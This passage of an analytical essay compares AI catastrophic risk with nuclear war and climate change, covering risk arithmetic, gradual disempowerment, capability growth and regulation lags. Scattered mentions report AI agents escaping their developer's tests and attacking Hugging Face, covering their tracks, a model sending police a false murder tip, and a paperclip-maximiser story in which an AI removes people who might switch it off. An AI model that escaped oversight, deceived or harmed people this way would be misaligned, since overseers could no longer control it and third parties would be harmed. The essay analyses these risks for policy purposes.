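| 0.5% from the start | 33% |
| 1% for 40 years, then 0.5% | 45% |

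Halving the risk at the start removes 22 percentage points, but halving it after 40 years removes only 10. Waiting therefore loses more than half the benefit of the same reform.

Delay does a different kind of harm with nuclear weapons than with climate change. Carbon dioxide emitted during a delay stays in the air and makes the remaining task harder, but after 40 years without a nuclear war, the risk from those years is past. A leader at that point still faces a 33% chance of war over the next 40 years, and halving the yearly risk would cut it to 18%. Late action is well worth taking, but people have to sustain it, because the cumulative chance of war keeps rising as long as the yearly risk is above zero. Holding the risk to 10% over a century would require a yearly chance of about one in 950.

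### How high the yearly chance is

Rendall thinks the yearly risk is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. Over 80 years, the first rate gives a total risk of 55% and the second 0.008%. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2008 that crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by themselves added between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 comes to about 0.05% a year. Their question left out smaller nuclear wars, which explains some of the gap between their estimate and Rendall's.

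The absence of nuclear war since 1945 makes a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe, but it is only weak evidence on whether the risk was closer to 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war is less than 2% at a yearly risk of 5%, 45% at 1%, and 92% at 0.1%. The record therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one.

Near misses provide some more evidence. The Lancet Commission, which Common Dreams quotes, counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. In one of the best-known close calls, in September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

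Twenty-one close calls in 63 years is one every three years. For these alone to produce a 1% yearly risk of war, each would need about a 3% chance of ending in one. If someone like Petrov would nearly always have stopped the process, so that the typical chance was one in 1,000, the yearly risk would be about 0.03%. The count may be too low, since governments keep such events secret. It also covers different kinds of failure. The bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs could have killed a great many people, but it probably would not have started a war. Kristensen and Korda think AI has mainly supporting roles in nuclear command so far, but it could add another source of false alarms.

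### The case that deterrence worked

Many strategists see the same history as a success. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, and fear of nuclear retaliation is the obvious explanation. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Sagan writes that popular books in the 1980s argued that deterrence could not hold even for the immediate future. Those critics were too pessimistic, since deterrence has held for four more decades.

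The long peace could still be partly luck. Rendall reports that great powers have averaged about two wars with each other per century in modern times. At that rate, 80 years without one would happen by chance about a fifth of the time.

Suppose, though, that deterrence deserves all the credit. As a rough calculation, assume that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a great-power war that kills 70 million people, about as many as the Second World War. Deterrence would then prevent 1.4 million expected deaths a year, a generous estimate because most great-power wars have been much smaller. If a nuclear war would kill two billion people, deterrence saves lives on average only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The superforecasters' figure is slightly below that limit, and a 1% yearly chance is about 14 times the limit.

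This calculation leaves out freedom, which supporters of the bomb also wanted to protect. The philosopher McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observed that supporters of nuclear weapons tended to fear the Soviets more than nuclear war, while opponents tended to fear nuclear war more. Rendall replies that Soviet rule over the United States might have lasted a few decades, while the effects of a nuclear war could be permanent. The calculation also leaves out later generations, and including them would make the limit on the yearly chance of nuclear war much stricter.

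### How much late action achieved

Governments also limited the spread of the bomb better than many people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Some of this success came from what remained of the 1946 plans. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them, and is much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority would have been. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it, and those with it promised to work towards disarmament. But the policy failed with France, India and Pakistan, which received help with peaceful nuclear technology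 and went on to build weapons, according to Summerscales.

The cuts in the superpowers' arsenals are harder to credit to treaties. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union signed major agreements in 1987 and 1991, but the Cold War was ending at the same time. In 1991 both governments also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Improved relations made the treaties possible, and the treaties made the cuts easier to verify and harder to reverse.

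Having fewer warheads mainly limits the damage a war could do. The likelihood of war depends more on crises, false alarms and how many missiles are ready to fire at short notice. If the 1983 estimate of how a 100-megaton attack on cities would affect the climate was even roughly right, today's arsenals are still large enough to disrupt it.

Rendall thinks Western governments missed a chance for much deeper change at the end of the Cold War. Some of what they did achieve is now being lost. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a final document. But 99 countries had signed or joined a treaty banning nuclear weapons by the end of 2025, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided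 over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), though none of the nine nuclear powers had.

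## Whether AI risk builds slowly, and which lessons apply

A nuclear war could be over in hours, but governments took decades to build the weapons for it. An AI catastrophe could also be sudden after its causes had built up slowly. The lessons of climate change and the arms race depend mostly on whether those causes are building up now, not on how sudden the disaster would be. If the danger isn't accumulating, a government that waits ten years can act as well then as now.

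### One decisive event or many small ones

Ord's picture of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event is still the usual one for AI. Kasirzadeh calls it the decisive hypothesis and illustrates it with a story Bostrom published in 2003. A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, so it gets rid of them, and it can also use the atoms in their bodies. The causal steps are as follows:

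1. A single misaligned system starts the disruption.
2. The disruption spreads quickly, because finance, energy and manufacturing all depend on one another and on the system.
3. Nothing pushes back. More computing power makes the system better at acquiring computing power, and each gain leaves people less able to intervene.

The third step is the weakest, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, which would limit a paperclip maker for some time. The first step assumes that one system is far ahead of everything its opponents have, including their own AI. If abilities instead grow in stages at several companies, there should be smaller failures first, as there were in July 2026, and people could learn from them. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the failures are visible and the companies change course.

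In Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. The harms reinforce one another, and society gets worse at repairing them. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it never recovers.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and faked videos have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who trust nobody start rioting, governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

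The trigger, a blackout across three continents, would be a global catastrophe even without the decline before it, so the story can't show how much that decline contributed to the collapse. Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the collapse would be permanent, since past civilisations fell without ending humanity. She argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. But COVID-19 is also evidence that a connected world can recover, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its old level in 2021.

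Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the strongest objection. He points out that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse. Society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people who lose their jobs or privacy usually organise against whoever they blame. He doesn't find this wholly reassuring, because he thinks the conflict could be very disruptive and could begin before AI comes close to the abilities people fear.

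The disagreement is about whether damage weakens society's ability to repair it. A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. If AI adds *s* points of damage to society each year and people repair a fixed fraction *r* of the outstanding damage, the total levels off at *s*/*r*. With *s* at 1.1 and *r* at 20%, the total never exceeds 5.5 points.

If damage also weakens repair, so that *r* falls by one percentage point for each point of damage, *D*, people repair *D*(0.2 − 0.01*D*) points a year, which is never more than one point. If AI adds 0.9 points a year, the damage settles a little below 7, but if AI adds 1.1, it keeps growing. A small increase in yearly harm thus turns a chronic problem into a collapse, and the two cases would look much the same for many years. The organised resistance that Jedlička expects would instead raise *r* as damage grows, which would prevent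 the collapse.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no trigger. In this account, governments and markets serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Consumers have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work.

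AI could remove the second reason, and then weaken the first:

- **Work.** A calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually take over both jobs.
- **Competition.** Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. AI workers need no sleep and can be copied for the price of the computing power, and employers pay no payroll tax on them.
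- **Skills.** Young people who expect a machine to do a job stop training for it, which makes the machine more necessary.
- **Government.** A state that raises most of its money from AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens content, and AI also gives it better means of influencing them.
- **Politics.** Companies that gain from the change can spend their profits on lawmakers and public opinion, so the institutions that might have slowed it down weaken too.

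This could happen even if no AI system is misaligned in the ordinary sense and nobody wants the result. In the milder version, people stay rich while an ever larger share of the economy has nothing to do with them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

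States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent for governments that need their people less. Many political scientists think these governments answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them, though others disagree. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. So democratic institutions can last at least half a century after a state comes to depend less on its citizens' taxes, if they were strong to begin with. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army.

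Critics reply that people could own shares in AI companies, or governments could tax those companies and share out the money. They add that if every AI system reliably served its user, people could ask their systems where things were heading and change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, puts gradual disempowerment at perhaps a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to an aligned AI is bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and whether society would fail to deal with the problems as they emerge.

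Taxes and shares would probably work if voters demanded them while their votes still counted. The suggestion to wait for problems to emerge is weaker, because governments have taken that approach to climate change since 1979. Each step would have beneficiaries who would resist undoing it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have at a given moment from the chance that they can never get it back. Disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. A hospital that lets software schedule its operations has delegated a decision, but its managers can still change the rules or cancel the contract. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers decide where they are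 going without flying the plane.

Some causes of AI risk are building up now. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agent services a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete first with teams of humans and AI, then with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects their human members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still hold every job.

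These are causes of a loss of power, and the loss itself is much harder to detect. The best single measure may be labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism implies a lasting fall in that share. If AI took over a large part of office work and the share hardly moved, that would seriously weaken their argument.

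### The comparison with nuclear winter

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following February, security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argued that today's AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war because its harms spread through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. They said these harms had already begun, with disinformation, political polarisation and faked media. They also warned that treating AI like a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

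They are right that a technology's indirect effects can be worse than its direct ones, and that experts can miss them for decades, as military planners missed the effects of smoke. Someone who thinks only about rogue superintelligence could miss an equally important effect of AI on jobs or elections.

The comparison fails as a guide to timing, though. Nuclear winter needs a nuclear war to trigger it, and would then arrive very fast. The Wall Street Journal's *One Nuclear War Can Ruin the Whole Climate* (2025) puts the damage within months or years, compared with decades and centuries for the worst effects of warming. Polarisation that builds up over a decade without a triggering event is more like warming than nuclear winter. The article on AI harms is also nearly three years old, and its list of current harms doesn't include AI agents breaking into companies. Such break-ins are much closer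 to the attacks that the 2023 statement was about.

### How fast AI improves and how fast governments respond

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The AI is normally much quicker than the expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

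If a response takes *L* months and the horizon doubles every *T* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) before the response arrives. At METR's current rate, the horizon would double nearly seven times during a two-year lag, growing about a hundredfold.

Agents may be improving more slowly on ordinary work than METR's rate implies. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four numbers gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, and the October level is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. This table shows how much the doubling time matters.

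| Doubling time | Growth during a one-year lag | Two-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |
| 5 months (rough estimate from OpenAI's figures) | 5 times | 28 times | 4,000 times |
| 7 months (METR's earlier long-run trend) | 3 times | 11 times | 380 times |

The last column shows that a five-year response is slow at any of these rates. It is not a forecast, because few trends of this kind continue unchanged for five years.

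The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it against general-purpose models about five years later, in August 2026. The original draft had no specific rules for such models. Legislators agreed on them in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the omission obvious. International law has moved more slowly. Governments agreed in 2013 to begin UN talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and took 13 years, until November 2026, to agree to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. If the horizon METR measures kept growing at its current rate, it would increase a hundredfold before there was a draft to vote on.

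Some responses are much faster than treaties. AI companies have tightened their safeguards from one model to the next, and California passed SB 53 in 2025, two years after the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Slower responses, such as treaties, matter most for measures that companies won't take voluntarily.

Task length does not measure danger. A model that can rebuild a large program may be harmless, while the false murder tip that Claude sent to the police took only a web form. METR (2026) published a list of warnings by one of the researchers behind the measure:

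- The estimates are imprecise. The figure for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.
- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen than for software.
- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more before it makes sense to automate them.

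The November tests included some work that calls for judgement, such as designing new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such benchmarks and real work is widening, because at 80% reliability the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which predates the new tasks, says the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will cause serious harm, partly because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

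Witkin is right about harm, since a longer horizon makes only one of the conditions for a catastrophe easier to meet. But the comparison with governments doesn't depend on the horizon measuring danger. A rule written for the systems of 2026 will apply to the systems of 2028, and even at the slower rates, those systems will be able to do much that the rule's writers never tested.

### Acting before the harm is visible

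Delay made climate change harder to stop because carbon dioxide accumulated in the air. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that anyone can download. Once the developer publishes it, copies remain on thousands of computers, and no later law can recall them. Dangerous models that stay on a company's own servers don't accumulate in this way, because the company can withdraw them quickly. So the lesson about delay applies most to irreversible steps, and much less to a chatbot's everyday mistakes.

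The lesson from climate change does not extend to setting a budget for AI risk. Governments can work out how fast emissions must fall because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. Researchers can measure how much computing power a developer used to train an AI model, or how well the model performs, but no known law converts either measurement into a probability of catastrophe.

The closest thing to a budget is a recent proposal from OpenAI, which published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested using the measure to pace development, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.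 Even a perfect measure of ability would not show which level is too high.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, warns about such limits. It recalls how people came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. After 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The essay compares this to the arguments over when artificial general intelligence will arrive, as if AI would be safe the day before and dangerous the day after.

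Early action against AI also gives up more benefits than early action against fossil fuels. The essay remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of coal, which powered the Industrial Revolution, but the point holds for the choice governments face now. Solar panels can replace a coal-fired power station, but a country that forgoes frontier AI has no similar substitute.

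Whether a year's pause in AI development is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk and how much harm the delay does. If there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the expected death toll is eight million. A pause that cut that chance to 0.9% would save 800,000 expected lives, so it would be worthwhile unless a year without new models led to more deaths than that, for instance by delaying medicines. If the pause achieved nothing because nobody used the time, even a small loss would be too much. People disagree about whether a year of delay in AI helps or hurts, while economists studying climate change argue about how much a year of delay costs.

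Waiting for a disaster to prompt action is a poor plan in either field. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 as crises that changed much less than campaigners had hoped. It describes the same pattern after the Hugging Face attack, when shock gave way to the reply that OpenAI had switched the safeguards off for a test, and then to other news. The attack did have some effect. OpenAI says that staff time spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after the attack. But it is easier for a company to spend its own money on its own problem than for a government to pass a law.

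### Lock-in without power stations

Fossil fuels became hard to give up partly because power stations last so long that only about 2.5% wear out in a typical year. AI chips go out of date in roughly five years, so their owners replace about 20% a year. A government that changed the rules for new chips would reach most of the world's AI computing within a few years. Data center buildings and power lines last longer, but they could serve other purposes.

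The greater worry is that habits and organisations will come to depend on AI. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that the researchers would find it hard to do without the agents. Agents only recently became good enough to justify such a trade, so this kind of dependence can form in a year or two, while oil took decades to become indispensable. Collingridge said that control is easiest early, and with AI that early period may be much shorter.

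The loss of skills that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make the dependence harder to reverse. A bank that cancelled its contract for AI agents tomorrow could still have staff who remember how to assess a loan. After ten years of relying on the agents, it might have to train new staff with nobody left to teach them.

Jedlička lists lock-in among the mechanisms that could redirect AI's development, but also the movements that form against a technology and the different paths that countries take. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new weapon to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. The comparison is a useful reminder that lock-in is not inevitable. It fits nuclear weapons less well, though, because the first American and Soviet bomb programmes were secret and hardly any citizens knew there was a decision to make.

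### Measuring AI from outside

The lesson to start measuring early applies to AI, possibly more than any other lesson, because slow harms leave so little trace. Nobody could have agreed on cutting emissions without a record of carbon dioxide in the air, and arms treaties had to wait for satellites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control could shrink in steps too small to detect until people had already ceded their authority. It suggests borrowing methods that track the same quantity over many years. An army might track how often officers overrule a targeting system and how long they look at its advice before accepting it.

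AI is harder to measure than atmospheric carbon dioxide. Anyone with the right instrument can sample the air, but an outsider needs the developer's permission to study a frontier model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about the best access any outsider has had. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

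METR's conclusions strengthened the case for monitoring. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the danger of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check a model before they use it to develop its replacement.

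To guard against a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, modelled on the inspection of nuclear material. For an accumulative one, she proposes many separate bodies that each monitor a sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She accepts that identifying the warning signs will take a lot of research. The financial comparison also gives reason to doubt this approach, because regulators in 2007 had far better data than anyone has on AI, and most of them missed the crisis.

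### Free riders

A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. If cutting a tonne costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage around the world, a country that would suffer 2% of the damage gains only $4, so it does better by letting others cut. Likewise, a safety test that delays a product costs an AI company sales, while most of the people the test protects are not the company's customers or shareholders.

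Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies in a few countries build frontier models. Having so few companies doesn't make any one company's share of the benefit of holding back much larger, so the temptation not to do so remains. But it does make enforcement easier, because a few companies can watch one another and each can promise to hold back only as long as the others do. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs than like coal. However, the CFC makers expected to sell the replacements, and DuPont didn't think that missing a year would leave it behind for good. An AI company that fears falling behind for good has a strong reason to cheat.

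The number of developers may not stay small. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, who argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm AI does once it is in use. Better disease surveillance and faster software repair are examples. Climate campaigners were slow to accept adaptation. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, called belief in it a kind of laziness in 1992 and did not change his mind until 2008. By then, many of the places that most needed sea walls and drought planning had lost years of preparation.

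The history of climate policy also gives reason not to decide too early which countries are free riders. China refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, though it is still the largest emitter. American AI companies sometimes cite China as the reason they can't slow down. China may well turn out to be the obstacle to a slowdown, but someone who had dismissed it in 2009 would have been wrong about where cheap clean energy would come from.

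### Whether the danger would ever end

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks matters for how long any of these efforts must last. AI misuse is a state risk, because it persists as long as capable models and people who want to do harm with them exist. Misaligned AI is harder to classify. It would be a transition risk if developers found a dependable way to give AI systems the goals they intend and everyone used it, because the danger would then be over, like the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the air.

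If no such method exists, each new generation of models brings a new risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 0.5% per generation, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk would be about 10% over 20 generations and 18% over 40. The danger would last as long as companies kept building new generations, and faster development would increase the risk per year. Misalignment risk would therefore accumulate like a state risk, even though each new generation is a transition.

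Delay has a different effect in the transition case. Suppose the critical moment is equally likely to come in any of the next 20 years, and adequate safeguards take ten years to prepare. Work that starts now has a 50% chance of being ready in time. The chance falls to 25% if work starts in five years, and to zero if it starts in ten. Each year of waiting lowers the chance by the same five percentage points, whereas on the carbon curve the early years of delay do little damage and the late ones are ruinous. Late safeguards also lack the partial benefit of late nuclear disarmament, because they protect nobody once the critical moment has passed.

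Gradual disempowerment has no critical moment to prepare for. People could notice it after ten years, or thirty, and still recover if they had kept enough votes, money and skills. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would already have given these up.

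## The objection that AI risks are not yet immediate

Many people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but think governments should wait to act. Saying the risks are "not immediate" can mean at least four things: that dangerous systems are far off, that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now, that early rules will probably be wrong and hard to undo, or that a smaller incident will give warning before a large one. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and a claim may hold for misuse but not for misalignment.

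Even if all four were true, AI would stay on the list of global catastrophic risks, because its place there depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how likely they are over a long period, which for the Lancet Commission ends in 2100. A pandemic that kills 50 million people in 2060 is as much a global catastrophe as one that kills 50 million next year, and most of the harm from climate change is also decades away. Timing does affect how much governments should spend now, and on what, because a danger 30 years away leaves time to learn about it.

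### How far off dangerous systems are

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, says "we are very far away" in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* (New York Times, September 2026). He would worry much more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so.

He may be right about the ranking, but a danger can rank below pandemics and still belong on the list. He also considers only an AI that escapes, not one that people misuse. A virus is the most likely weapon in a catastrophe caused by AI misuse, so concern about viruses already includes part of the concern about AI.

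Others in the article think the fear came before the evidence. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement was developing many of these ideas, and says that too many thinkers still fit every event into the same story. His criticism is a good reason to check their interpretations but only weak evidence against their conclusion. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, decades before anyone could measure the effect.

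In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges the bolder prediction that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. Refuting that prediction would not rule out a 1% chance of the same outcome.

The fullest argument that the danger is distant comes from Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial, and they expect AI's abilities to keep growing. Their point is that abilities affect the world only through a series of slower steps:

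1. **Invention.** Researchers find a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the method into products.
3. **Adoption.** A person or a firm decides to use a product.
4. **Diffusion.** Use spreads through the economy, and firms, habits and laws change to suit it.

Safety concerns slow these steps most where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis shows why people are cautious. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

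Organisations change slowly even when safety is not a concern. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Some knowledge also comes only from trials in the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while a program taught itself chess in a few hours.

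Narayanan and Kapoor expect large effects to take decades, however fast the underlying methods improve. They add that organisations guard against misalignment by giving a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. For example, if a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

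"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers kept measuring, and within weeks they had all but ruled out a collision. If the odds had gone up instead, engineers would have needed several of the seven remaining years to prepare a mission to deflect it. A speculative risk therefore justifies measuring at once, and preparing early wherever preparation is slow.

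Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they explain that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of changing an organisation. The important question for misuse is whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and the table applies it to several harms.

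| Harm | Does it need wide adoption first? |
|---|---|
| A small group uses a model to help make a pathogen | No |
| A gang uses a model to break into hospitals | No |
| AI agents escape from their developer's own tests | No |
| A misaligned system disrupts the power grids it runs | Yes |
| People gradually lose influence to AI at work and in government | Yes |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 belongs in the third row. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI never intended to release the models involved. No customer had adopted them, so slow adoption did not delay the harm. Expecting systems to prove themselves on less important work first didn't help either, because the harm happened during a test.

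Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have changed their position in response. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, such as hacking. They still think that effects on society will be slow, and they see the incidents as evidence for what they call the continuity hypothesis. In their view, the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

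Critics dispute the claim that AI will spread slowly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also rejects the advice not to prepare for risks that don't seem immediate enough. The two sides interpret the same adoption figures differently. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, discussed a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Some of the other uses were as simple as transcribing notes.

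That September they also said they were more likely to be wrong if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeated the condition in July. The following month their team published a test of it, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The original researchers judged the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and spent less than half their budget for AI services.

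The team acknowledges that two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to its own AI, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion. AI that improves itself is probably closer than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor first made their exception for it.

Even slow change can end badly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that a slow change can still be unlike any that past technologies brought. Fossil fuels spread over more than a century, long enough for whole economies to depend on them before most governments took the damage seriously.

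Slow adoption of AI is no reason to think the danger of misuse is distant. The practical difficulty of making a weapon is a better reason to think so. Slow adoption does delay the misalignment harms that require AI to be in charge of important systems, but it does little about accidents inside the companies that build the models, which adopt AI fastest and give their agents a great deal of access.

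### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both. His main complaint was that the editorial ignored a basic rule of risk management, which is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, airlines inspect their engines even when they also have trouble with lost luggage.

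Price's rule shows that the larger danger deserves some attention, but it doesn't rule out the distraction claim, which is that this attention takes away from work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks that claim into its premises, such as the premise that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, or that it makes technology executives more prominent in the debate. Each supposed effect raises three questions: whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms.

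The claim about investment is weak on the second question. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and it would also explain why more people began to worry about AI. The claim about executives is stronger, because an executive who resists regulation and offers self-regulation instead could well draw attention away from current harms.

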